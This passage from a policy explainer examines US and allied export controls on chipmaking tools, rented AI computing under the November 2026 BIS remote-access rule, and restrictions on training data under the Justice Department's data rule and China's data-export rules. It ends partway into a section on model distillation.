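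BIS largely exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, from both rules on the grounds that their governments can control the equipment themselves. The exemption depends on where the exporter is, so it covers ASML when it ships from the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron when it ships from Japan, but generally not a Japanese company's factory in Malaysia.

### What Chinese plants bought from the five toolmakers

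The House Select Committee on the CCP obtained sales data from all five toolmakers. Chinese customers spent $38 billion on their products and services in the 2024 financial year, 66% more than in 2022. This was 39% of the companies' combined revenue, and the share was highest at Tokyo Electron, at 44%, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025).

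This total is weaker evidence about parts than about machines. It may include spares and repairs from the toolmakers, but the committee did not survey the companies that sell pumps, valves and optics to Chinese toolmakers. It also combines equipment for advanced and ordinary chips, and seems to include purchases by foreign-owned plants in China.

The lithography figures are more revealing because they show buyers moving to the best model still on sale. The Netherlands put three of ASML's newest DUV models under export control in late 2023. Chinese orders for an older model, the NXT:1980i, then nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. It can also make 7-nanometre chips, though less efficiently, and at the time its sale was barred only to certain advanced plants in China. The table gives China's share of the number of machines ASML sold. Immersion machines, the more capable kind, print through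 a thin layer of water.

| ASML machines | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, interviewed in ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, estimates that China imported roughly 90 immersion machines a year in 2024 and 2025. He argues that at this rate China could approach or match American AI chip production within a decade. But Bernstein's David Dai told the Hindustan Times that Chinese plants "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have. Both could be right, since more machines would let China make more chips of the same size. Those chips would be expensive to make, however. Industry insiders estimate that only about 40% of the chips on a wafer are usable when a plant uses older machines this way, compared with the usual 80%.

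### Three governments, three sets of rules

Since 2019, the Netherlands has blocked ASML from selling its best machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, to China. The Dutch and Japanese governments also have country-wide controls on advanced tools, similar to the American ones. Their rules differ most from the American rules in how they treat individual customers. An American toolmaker needs a licence to sell almost anything to a Chinese chip company on the Entity List, while Dutch and Japanese toolmakers face narrower limits.

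Sales figures reflect this difference. In 2024 the three American companies together sold $786 million of equipment to Chinese companies that were already on a US restriction list. Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion. Between 2022 and 2024 such sales fell by 56% at the American companies and more than tripled at the other two. Some of the lists restrict only investment, so even the American companies did not always need a licence for these sales.

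American suppliers also found other customers. Lam Research's revenue from companies already restricted fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024, while its revenue from companies the government restricted later rose by about $2 billion. The House Select Committee on the CCP suspects that some of the new buyers were buying on behalf of the companies already restricted. The figures fit that suspicion but do not prove it, because a new plant may have been buying its first machines.

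Each toolmaker told the committee that it complied with export controls or had sufficient procedures to do so, and the committee did not accuse any of them of breaking the law. Some executives have played down their need for China. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said that demand would lead to plants elsewhere if China were excluded, after perhaps "a temporary hiccup". *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, argued in October 2026 that further restrictions would speed up China's development of competing technology.

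### The MATCH Act

The committee recommended that BIS control far more equipment for the whole of China, ask industry which components are critical, and restrict those too. In April 2026, members of Congress took up part of this in the MATCH Act. AIP's record of the House bill, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026), gives the bill's purpose as restricting certain chipmaking equipment "and components therefor".

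The Senate version gives allies 150 days to adopt comparable controls, extendable by up to 90. If diplomacy fails and further delay would harm national security, Commerce must apply American rules to the allies' machines. According to Senator Pete Ricketts's office (2026), the Senate bill also designates every facility of China's leading chip companies (CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC) and cuts them off from foreign equipment, servicing and technical support. BIS could already do much of this by withdrawing the exemption for the 33 countries, but the bill would make it mandatory and set a deadline.

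The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach it to the annual defence bill. After that, the bill needed no further approval from congressional leaders. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that negotiators replaced the servicing ban with a requirement for US permission, but Eastland's sources said the bill had changed very little, so the servicing terms remain uncertain.

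The Dutch government opposes the bill. Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson calling extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". The Dutch lawmaker Bart Groothuis complained that Washington wanted to stop European machine sales while letting American firms sell AI chips to China. Some American opponents prefer to leave the president free to bargain. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, points out that the Dutch had already taken over the licensing of two older ASML machines in September 2024 after updating their own controls.

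### Should BIS list the parts?

Supporters of listing parts want to make Chinese toolmakers solve every problem at once. Toolmakers that can import good pumps, power supplies and optics can concentrate on the few components that nobody will sell them. The House Select Committee on the CCP adds that China was investing heavily in its own tools long before the controls, so new restrictions would give it little extra motive. Chinese toolmakers' market share was growing from a low base before October 2022 and kept growing afterwards, but this does not show whether the controls contributed, because nobody knows what the share would have been without them.

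Opponents fear that foreign buyers will stop using American parts. In 1998 Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Townhall, 2026), by a former congressman who voted for that change, says it encouraged foreign manufacturers to develop satellites without American components and advertise them as such. Toolmakers could likewise replace American valves, since Japanese and European firms already make good ones. Removing every chip that depends on American tools would be far harder, which is why BIS tied its December 2024 rules to chips.

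HBM was well suited to listing because three companies made nearly all of it, a single number distinguished it from ordinary memory, and most of it went into AI chips and similar processors. Precision optics have almost as few suppliers, but an American listing would depend on German cooperation, because Zeiss is in Germany, one of the 33 exempt countries, and a lens contains no chip. General-purpose pumps are poor candidates because they have many makers and dozens of civilian uses.

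The committee's proposal to consult industry could lead buyers to stockpile parts, as they did with HBM. Toolmakers could name the critical parts in confidence, but BIS would eventually have to publish the list, and buyers could stock up as soon as they guessed what was on it. Stockpiling works well for valves, which keep for years, but photoresist usually lasts less than a year, so a plant that lost its supply would soon run short. Japanese companies make most of the advanced photoresists, and the Japanese government, rather than the US government, would have to stop the sales.

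## How does export control reach rented computing power?

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy H100 chips could usually rent them in another country. The chips stayed in a data centre in, say, Malaysia, while the customer sent programs and data over the internet and got back a trained model or a stream of answers. BIS had long treated such remote access as a service outside the EAR. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion on grid and cloud computing.

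The position became useful to Chinese companies once the United States restricted sales of AI chips in October 2022. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were soon among the largest importers of the most advanced American chips, according to National Law Review. Some of those chips probably went on to China, but data centre operators could also keep them and sell their computing power to Chinese customers, apparently lawfully. The October 2023 licence requirement for restricted-country companies covered chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, but BIS did not say whether a chip in a Malaysian data centre was "for" the Chinese company renting it.

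BIS has not said how much computing power Chinese companies obtain this way. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that China could have remote access to the equivalent of about 1 million H100s by the end of 2026. The institute gives a range of 680,000 to 1.46 million, and its central projection for the end of 2027 is 2.8 million. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) reports the institute's estimate that rented chips could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity at the end of 2026 and a third a year later. These projections are rough and evidently assume that renting continues, but they are the best public evidence of the size of the gap.

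### Earlier attempts to close the gap

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report any who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement drew on an executive order on AI that President Trump revoked a year later, and Commerce does not appear to have finalised any of the proposal. Even in force, the rules would have done little about a Malaysian company that ran its own data centre and did not resell another company's services.

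In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, so the rule's indirect restriction on renting was never applied. At the same time, BIS issued guidance warning that a seller might need a licence if it knew that a cloud company would train a model for a Chinese customer and that the model would serve weapons programmes or military intelligence. It also advised exporters to check data centres above 10 megawatts more closely. But the guidance added no new licence requirement, so data centres still seemed to be allowed to train ordinary commercial models for Chinese companies.

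Congress tried to settle the question by statute. Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, introduced the Remote Access Security Act after arguing that "physical export controls" did not stop China from reaching American technology "through the cloud", as quoted in Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The House passed the bill, but the Senate had not done so by early December 2026, and the bill will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027 unless the Senate acts first. According to WilmerHale, BIS had pressed for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power.

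### What the November 2026 rule does

BIS then acted without the bill. On 19 November 2026 it put into force "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", an interim final rule, so the public could still comment after it took effect. BIS (2026) said that cloud computing had made it increasingly possible for people in countries that may not receive American chips to use them remotely, and that the rule aligns the protections for remote access with those for physical shipments.

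The announcement also described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Agencies do not normally attribute their own rules to others. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. WilmerHale interprets the wording as a sign of disagreement within the government about whether to issue the rule.

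The central provision is a new section of the EAR, 744.24. Like other catch-all controls, it restricts the hardware, without making computing power itself an export. A seller needs a licence to send listed AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the seller knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" (the sum of the TPP of all the chips in question) to or for restricted-country companies. The section does not cover memory sold on its own (3A090.c) or chips that fall below every threshold in 3A090, so a Malaysian data centre full of H20s could still serve Chinese customers under it. No licence exceptions apply, and BIS can also impose the requirement on a particular company through an "is informed" letter.

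BIS decides case by case whether to license the rental of chips to companies from restricted countries. It still presumes denial for direct sales to those companies, apart from the path it opened in January 2026 for chips such as the H200. A data centre in Norway could therefore get a licence to rent Nvidia's newer B200 chips to a Chinese company that would be very unlikely to get a licence to buy them. This makes some sense because the operator can still cut off a tenant's access.

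A control on sales alone would miss chips that are already installed. Suppose a Norwegian operator buys 2,000 H100s to serve local banks and, two years later, rents 800 of them to a subsidiary of a company in Shenzhen. The chips do not move, but the EAR define an in-country transfer as a change in the end use or end user of an item within a foreign country, and BIS treats the new contract as such a transfer. The operator needs a licence before it starts the service, even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. The same applies to an American company that runs a data centre abroad. So that operators know this, a seller that ships without a licence must tell the recipient about the requirement.

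### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

The H100's exact TPP is 15,832, so the threshold in chips is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

An operator can rent out 757 H100s without crossing the limit. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s would exceed it, as would five large B200 racks, which hold 72 chips each. These are a small fraction of the chips in a modern AI data centre. The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the limit, although that allowance counted chips delivered rather than computing power rented.

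Even so, 757 H100s can do a good deal. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours for its V3 training run, on H800s with the same TPP as the H100. At that rate the run would take

2,800,000 ÷ 757 ≈ 3,700 hours, or about five months

The 757 chips are too few to train a much larger model in a practical time. The abolished control on model weights applied to models trained with 10^26 operations or more. At 40% of their peak speed, a reasonable assumption for a large training run, the chips would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second and need more than ten years to reach 10^26. BIS has in effect left room for a Chinese company to train a model like V3 slowly abroad, while requiring a licence for the capacity that the largest models need.

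The threshold measures how much capacity a customer rents at once, not how long the customer keeps it. A data centre needs a licence to rent 3,000 H100s to a company for a week, which is about 500,000 chip-hours, but not to rent it 757 for a year, which is about 6.6 million. This suits a control on training, because a developer in a hurry needs many chips at the same time. It is less suited to a control on running finished models, which a company can do on a modest number of chips for years.

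### Adding up small contracts

Customers could easily get round a limit on each contract by signing several. BIS therefore counts capacity across "linked data centres", meaning separate sites whose networks let them share resources and work as one. The link may be purely digital. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves restricted-country customers from the rest.

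Here is how some arrangements would probably fare, assuming all the data centres are outside the United States and no other restricted-country customers use them.

| Arrangement | Total | Licence under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| One Chinese company rents 700 H100s at one site | 11.1 million TPP | No |
| One Chinese company rents 300 at each of three linked sites | 14.2 million TPP | Yes |
| Three unrelated Chinese companies rent 300 each at one site | 14.2 million TPP | Probably, but lawyers describe the test differently |
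| One Chinese company rents 300 from each of three unconnected operators | 14.2 million TPP, but 4.7 million at each operator | Apparently not |

The third case depends on whether BIS adds together the computing power supplied to different customers. WilmerHale describe the count as covering the access that restricted-country companies receive at the data centre, which suggests one total for all of them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes computing power supplied to "a" restricted-country company and recommends tracking it for each group of related customers. If BIS uses one total, an operator with dozens of small Chinese clients might have exceeded the threshold without signing a single large contract, so the cautious course is to assume that it does.

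In the fourth case the customer has as much capacity as in the others. It could not easily train one large model across three unconnected sites, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but it could run a different experiment at each site or use all three to answer users' requests. Neither the customer nor the operators would need a licence under section 744.24, and an operator might not know about the other two contracts.

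Splitting contracts might supply a start-up, but it could hardly replace the capacity that the Institute for Progress estimates. To rent the equivalent of 1 million H100s in lots of 757, Chinese companies would need more than 1,300 unconnected data centres or operators.

### Knowing the customer's customer

A chip seller must now find out who rents from the data centre it supplies. To show that it did not know of a restricted use, the seller is expected to obtain the data centre's customer checks and keep them ready for BIS. The checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control by people or companies in restricted countries. BIS included this requirement to stop firms from escaping the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". If the data centre will not or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a restricted use.

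According to Holland & Knight, the preamble, in which BIS explains the rule, extends the requirement to a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted-country company or provides models to one. Covering training is a sensible precaution, because a Chinese developer could otherwise pay a Singaporean firm to rent the chips and run the training. Covering the provision of models is much wider. Many AI developers have some customers that are in China or Chinese-owned, and "providing models" could be read to cover a European company that trains one model for the whole world and sells access to it. BIS presumably did not intend to treat all the computing behind such a model as serving China, but companies will want it to say so.

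The ownership rules are also uneven, because the licence requirement depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, while the checks must look for any ownership or control. If a Chinese investor holds 30% of a Singaporean start-up, the data centre operator has to discover and record that holding. Whether it then needs a licence depends on whether the investor counts as the start-up's ultimate parent. Holland & Knight think BIS is reading that term broadly enough to include control without majority ownership.

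BIS made one exception, for commercial recommender systems, which rank, filter or suggest products or content to users. It lets a data centre abroad supply unlimited computing power to a Chinese shopping or video app, provided the power is used only for recommendations and the supplier files a report with BIS. The report must give the customer, the aggregate TPP and the supplier's checks. Systems that generate text, images, software or other new content do not qualify. However, a customer could use the same chips to train a language model, and the operator would have to monitor the customer's work to notice. Many cloud companies promise their customers not to do that.

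Katten also point out that the regulation's text and preamble conflict on this exception. The text removes the licence requirement for recommender systems, but under the preamble, operators serving them may continue for 90 days and then need a licence. A regulation's text normally prevails over its preamble, though an operator would be unwise to rely on that without asking BIS.

The same 90 days apply to data centres that were already providing more than the threshold to restricted-country companies. Their operators must have a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale observe that the rule does not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift, since an operator that continues an old service has neither shipped nor transferred anything. The phrase about future restrictions suggests that BIS expects to enforce this part mainly by refusing new chips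 to operators who ignore it. Comments close on 19 January 2027, four weeks before the deadline, so operators will probably have to apply before they know whether BIS will change the terms. BIS does not appear to have amended the rule by early December, as *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, 2026) still described it on 3 December as BIS had issued it.

### Licences for five more countries

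Section 744.24 depends on what sellers and operators know, but BIS has added a second control that applies regardless of their knowledge for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Any listed AI chip or server sent to one of these countries, or transferred within it, now needs a licence, even if the buyer is a local hospital ordering a single server. When BIS reviews an application, it considers American security interests, the country's own export controls and how well its officials cooperate with BIS. The other law firms' summaries do not mention the requirement that Holland & Knight report for the United Arab Emirates.

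The exemption for buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent applies only if the seller sends BIS a report by the first business day of the following month. The report must give the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further end users, the paragraph of the list entry, the product name, the TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS will therefore learn each month how much computing power American cloud companies are building up in Malaysia, and will learn about other companies' computing power there from licence applications.

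The exemption covers only the shipment of chips. An American cloud company can ship 10,000 chips to Malaysia without a licence, but if it knows it will rent 800 H100s there to a Chinese company, it needs a licence under section 744.24 like any other company. The exemption still favours American firms considerably, because a Singaporean competitor has to wait for BIS to approve every purchase. BIS presumably regards American companies as easier to supervise and punish.

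The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting national security officials. Without this power, operators could build their next data centres in a sixth country. Stan reports that Commerce will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence rules or Entity List designations.

### Was renting already forbidden?

The most disputed passage in the rule is in the preamble, where BIS states that its 2023 requirement for chips "for an entity" headquartered in a restricted country "is not, and has never been limited" to chips delivered to such a company. On this reading, the requirement also applied when the company bought the chips indirectly or remotely used more than half of a data centre's total computing power. BIS advised companies that had broken the requirement to submit a voluntary self-disclosure.

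This older control has no TPP threshold. If a data centre with 100 H100s rents 60 of them to a Chinese company, the rented chips have about 950,000 TPP, less than a tenth of the new limit, so section 744.24 does not apply. But the Chinese company uses 60% of the capacity, so by BIS's account a seller who knew of that plan in 2024 needed a licence. A seller to a data centre with 10,000 H100s that planned to rent 4,000 to the same company would not have needed one under this control, although that is 67 times as many chips.

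BIS has a reasonable textual argument. A seller can do something "for" a person without delivering anything to that person, and BIS would have had no obvious reason to choose the word if it meant only "to". Building a data centre around one Chinese tenant is also the clearest way to get round a ban on selling to that tenant.

The history, including BIS's old advice and its support for the Remote Access Security Act, suggests that the prohibition was not there all along. The May 2025 guidance warned sellers about weapons and military intelligence, which would have been much less useful if most large projects for Chinese tenants already needed a licence. Morrison Foerster call the claims about past deployments "contestable", and National Law Review mocks the idea that the prohibition already existed. American courts are often unwilling to uphold a penalty when an agency had not given fair notice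 of how it read its own rule, so a company accused of a violation in 2024 would have a serious defence.

Companies still have to decide whether to disclose possible violations to BIS. Disclosure may reduce the penalty, but it also tells BIS about conduct that may have been lawful, so Katten recommends taking legal advice first. Operators also face a difficulty with the chips themselves, because of General Prohibition Ten.

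### Can BIS do this, and can it enforce it?

WilmerHale doubts whether the Export Control Reform Act authorises every part of the rule. If BIS is licensing a service that foreigners sell to other foreigners, the old advice and the unpassed bill are both evidence that it lacks the authority to do so. BIS can reply that it is licensing the use of chips already under its jurisdiction, and that the Act expressly covers transfers within a foreign country. This reply is strongest for a new sale of chips to a data centre built for Chinese tenants, and weakest for a service that began before the rule, because nobody is then selling, moving or changing the use of anything.

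The burden falls on companies well beyond the chip trade. Chip sellers must collect information about people with whom they have no contract, and data centres must hand over details of customers who may compete with their suppliers. Katten advises banks that lend to data-centre projects to add export controls to their checks and loan terms. Small operators with anonymous, fast-changing customers will find the ownership checks hardest, and some may turn away Asian customers who have no connection with China.

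Enforcement is harder than for a shipment because customs officers have no goods to inspect at a border. The only evidence of a rental is in the operator's accounts and network records, which are usually in another country. A Chinese company can hide its identity by setting up a firm elsewhere with a nominee owner and renting through a reseller. BIS would then depend on the data centre to check its customers, and the data centre has a commercial reason not to check too thoroughly. BIS has some leverage over an operator that wants the next generation of American chips, because the operator needs to keep its suppliers, but it has less over a firm set up to serve one Chinese tenant and then close.

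Chinese companies can also still rent computing power in the United States. Section 744.24 applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and National Law Review points out that a chip installed in an American data centre has not been exported. This gap exists because the rules regulate the hardware and not the service, and the Remote Access Security Act would be one way to close it. US authorities can at least inspect a data centre in Virginia and order it to produce its records, which they cannot do in Johor without Malaysian help.

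## Are training data and model outputs controlled?

A company that rents chips to train a model must also supply the data. Developers of language models start with trillions of words, mostly copied from public web pages, and finish with smaller sets that people or other AI models wrote for training. No US rule restricts data exports on the grounds that the data is useful for training AI. But since April 2025, the Justice Department has restricted deals in some kinds of data to protect Americans' personal information, and its rule sometimes blocks the sale of a training set.

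### Why the EAR mostly miss data

The EAR cover commodities, software and technology, so they apply to a collection of web pages only if it counts as technology, which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Design drawings for a listed etching machine are technology, and sending them to China requires a licence. Gathering thousands of such drawings to train an AI design assistant doesn't remove that requirement, because the information in them is the same. Restaurant reviews and photographs of street signs do not explain how to make or use anything, so they do not normally meet the definition.

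Information that does meet the definition is still exempt if it is published. Under section 734.7 of the EAR, this roughly means that anyone can obtain it, for instance from a library or an open website, and pass it on without restriction. The Harvard Law Review essay on the Anthropic letter points out that the exemption also covers widely distributed software and protects the same free access to information as the sanctions exemption for books and films. Export law therefore doesn't stop a developer in Beijing from downloading most of what an American developer downloads.

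Some data is subject to fewer controls than the vacuum valve, which could still need a licence because of its buyer. Restaurant reviews, for example, are not an item subject to the EAR, so the catch-alls do not cover them. If an American sold them to Chinese military intelligence, the control on goods would not apply, but the separate control on Americans helping such agencies probably would.

BIS could argue that training data is information necessary for developing a model, and that a model is software. If that argument succeeded, private data sets would be EAR99 technology, and the catch-all controls would cover them. The argument has some basis, but the EAR defines development in terms of design work and testing, which fits engineering know-how better than raw text. The argument would also leave out published data, which is most of what developers use.

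### The Justice Department's data rule

The Justice Department published its rule, 28 CFR Part 202, in the Federal Register as *Preventing Access to US Sensitive Personal Data and Government Related Data* (2025). The main provisions took effect on 8 April 2025, and duties to investigate customers and audit some deals followed on 6 October. The department's published answers to questions, *Data Security Program* (2025), list six "countries of concern": China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela.

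The Justice Department's rule restricts deals that give the countries it lists, or "covered persons", access to Americans' sensitive data. Covered persons include foreign companies based in a listed country, people who mainly live in one, and foreign companies that are at least 50% owned by covered persons. Separate covered persons' stakes are added together, as they would be under the BIS Affiliates Rule, but that rule is suspended and the Justice Department's is not. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore cannot buy a large set of American medical records.

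Six kinds of data count as sensitive, and the rule generally applies once a deal involves "bulk" data.

| Kind of data about Americans | Bulk threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other large-scale biological data, such as a person's proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face and voice prints | 1,000 people |
| Locations precise to within 1,000 metres | 1,000 devices |
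| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data, including purchases | 10,000 people |
| Linked personal identifiers | 100,000 people |

The thresholds apply to all data transferred between the same two parties in the previous 12 months, so two sales of 6,000 patients' records each would exceed the health limit. If a dataset combines several kinds of data, the lowest of their thresholds applies. Records without names still count, because the department believes that a hostile government could identify people by combining enough of them. The restrictions apply to any amount of location data from certain military and government sites, and to any amount of data that a seller markets as being about government staff.

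The rule prohibits Americans from selling or licensing bulk data ("data brokerage") to covered persons. It also prohibits any deal that gives them bulk genomic or similar biological data. Employment, investment and contracting deals involving other kinds of bulk data are "restricted", meaning they can go ahead only if the American company follows security requirements from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which include masking or encrypting the data.

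### One data set from collection to training

Suppose a company in Texas prepares data for AI systems that answer medical questions. It uses public web pages about medicine, practice questions that it pays doctors to write, and notes on 30,000 American patients, with the names removed. The table shows what happens to each under the two sets of rules.

| Step | What the company does | EAR | Data rule |
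|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Copies web pages, buys the notes from American clinics | No licence | Does not apply between Americans |
| Cleaning | Hires a firm in Shenzhen to tidy the notes | No licence | Restricted |
| Labelling | Employs doctors in Chengdu to mark the diagnoses | No licence | Restricted |
| Sale | Sells all three ingredients to a developer in Beijing | No licence | Prohibited for the notes only |
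| Training | Trains its own model on the notes in Texas | No licence | Does not apply |
| Release | Sells access to that model in China | Disputed since the Anthropic letter | Prohibited if the company should know the model can reproduce the notes |

Labelling may be impractical even though the rule allows it. A doctor in Chengdu has to read a note to mark the diagnosis, and the masking that CISA requires may hide what he needs. The company could hire doctors in India instead. If it sold the notes to a German company, it would have to bar resale to a country of concern in the contract and report any breach within 14 days of learning about it.

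The last row comes from an example in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibited data-brokerage transactions*. The American subsidiary of a company from a country of concern trains a chatbot on health data and sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent. Selling to the parent is illegal if the subsidiary knows, or should know, that the right prompts can make the chatbot reproduce the data. This example would not cover a model that learned from the notes but cannot repeat them. A company would have to test whether its model can repeat them, and failing to extract the notes would not prove that nobody else could.

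### Privacy and AI capability

The Justice Department states that export controls do not address the flow of sensitive personal data, and presents its rule as filling that gap. The department's reasoning also involves artificial intelligence. A commentary in Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, explains the fear that hostile intelligence services will train AI systems on Americans' data to find and exploit particular people. That concern is about how AI might be used against Americans, and the rule is not meant to keep useful training data away from Chinese developers.

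The Code of Federal Regulations' *Sensitive personal data* (2025) excludes from the term data that does not relate to an individual, even if it is a trade secret, and data that is lawfully available to the public in widely distributed media. The Texas company can therefore sell all of its practice questions, which might improve a Chinese medical model more than the patients' notes would. It could also sell a private collection of solved programming problems, or recordings of robot arms folding laundry. Selling 100 human genomes would be illegal, although so few genomes are of little use for training.

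The rule therefore covers training sets about people, such as clinical records, face-recognition data, card purchases used to train fraud detectors, and records of how phones or cars move through a city. Ordinary photographs of people probably do not count as biometric identifiers unless somebody has put them into a system that recognises individuals. A separate 2024 statute is broader in this respect, because it bars data brokers from selling identifiable Americans' photos, videos and private messages, among other things, to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

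The risk of penalties and lawsuits may well lead a data seller to refuse a Chinese order of doubtful legality, even where a careful reading of the rule would allow it. National Law Review's *Looming Class Action Litigation Risk and DOJ’s Bulk Sensitive Data Transfer Rule* puts the maximum civil penalty at $368,136 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater, and reports that wilful violations can bring 20 years in prison. Private lawyers have also begun to cite breaches of the rule in class actions over website tracking.

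### China's rules on data leaving the country

China also restricts data exports, whatever the destination. Under provisions that the Cyberspace Administration of China issued in March 2024, a company generally needs to pass a government security assessment before it sends abroad the personal information of more than a million people, or sensitive information about 10,000 or more, in one calendar year. Smaller transfers usually require a standard contract or a certificate. Transfers of non-sensitive information about fewer than 100,000 people are exempt.

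The United States and China set the same thresholds for health data, but the consequences of crossing them differ. The United States bans an American company from selling 12,000 patients' records to a Chinese buyer unless the Justice Department grants a special licence. A Chinese company that wants to send as many records to an American buyer must ask the Cyberspace Administration for approval. Chinese law also generally expects patients to consent separately to the transfer, whereas consent does not lift the American ban.

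China's controls go further because they also cover "important data", which need not include personal information. This is data whose leak or misuse could endanger national security, the economy or public health, and every export of it needs an assessment. Under China's 2021 rules for cars, important data includes video of a car's surroundings that shows faces and number plates, as well as traffic records around military sites. A foreign carmaker that films Chinese streets to train a self-driving system therefore needs approval to send the video abroad. The American rule would apply to a similar dataset only if it included enough sensitive personal data, such as the movements of 1,000 cars.

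This broader category could let China hold back data because it is valuable for AI, though officials would have to justify doing so on security grounds. Companies were long unsure what counted as important data. The 2024 provisions reduced this uncertainty by letting them assume that data is not important unless an authority has told them or publicly announced that it is. The provisions also exempt personal information that a Chinese company receives from abroad, processes and sends back, provided it adds no Chinese personal data. This exemption can let data-labelling companies in China keep their foreign customers.

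### Does the data make a system military?

Some researchers think governments should pay much more attention to training data. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that the software and chips in an AI system are familiar components that existing rules already cover, since researchers developed deep neural networks between the 1960s and 1980s. They argue that the data the system learns from is the distinctive part. A network trained on labelled photographs of tanks can find tanks, and the same network trained on X-rays can find tumours.

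Khlaaf and her colleagues are mainly concerned about surveillance and targeting. Companies train large commercial models partly on personal information copied from the web or bought from brokers, and armies can use that information to identify people. The researchers cite as a precedent Lavender, an Israeli system that relied on personal data to select targets in Gaza, though it was not a large commercial model. They recommend restricting the flow of personal data, extending the restrictions to models trained on it, and possibly keeping it out of commercial models altogether.

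The example of the tanks is convincing, and BIS has controlled something similar. In 2020 it listed satellite-image software that lets users mark objects in images and train a network to recognise them. But it did not list the images themselves, and there are good reasons why images are harder to control.

Data is much easier to copy and move than hardware. A terabyte of labelled images fits on a drive the size of a matchbox and the seller keeps the original, whereas a shipment of 10,000 chips fills many crates. Once one lawful copy is in a foreign country, refusing a second licence achieves little unless the first buyer keeps its promise not to share the data.

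A buyer's use of data is also hard to monitor. Street scenes could train a delivery robot or a drone that targets vehicles, and the training looks the same from outside the data centre. Toolmakers' engineers visit chip plants, but nobody has to visit a data buyer, and a finished model does not come with a list of its training data.

Much of the data that matters to armed forces is not American. China's military can photograph American ships with its own satellites, and its police already hold more information about Chinese citizens than any American broker could sell. American rules can protect data that only Americans have. The most sensitive of this data, such as sonar recordings of submarines, is already secret. *Mind the Gap* also acknowledges that the US Munitions List may cover the data behind some AI weapons.

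The argument applies less well to general models. Claude Mythos 5 can find software vulnerabilities, which has obvious military uses, and a model can learn much of that skill from ordinary public code. Removing personal data from Mythos 5's training set would not have reduced this risk, and removing the code would have made the model useless for programming.

Before the Justice Department finished its rule, Khlaaf and colleagues complained that the executive order behind it did not extend to models. The chatbot example partly addresses this complaint. But they also maintain that no method reliably stops people from extracting personal data from a large model. If they are right, fully extending the restrictions to models would mean that sellers needed permission to offer almost any commercial language model abroad, provided the restrictions also covered information copied from public websites.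 The Justice Department avoided this by excluding public data.

### Training on another model's answers

Developers can also get training data through distillation, which means collecting the answers of an existing model (the teacher) and training a new one (the student) on them. Developers often legitimately distill their own models, usually to make a smaller version that costs less to run. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

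Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, gives an example of how little data it can take to train one model on another's outputs. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples. They used these to train an existing 72-billion-weight model from Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the answer to one expensive question can be reused.

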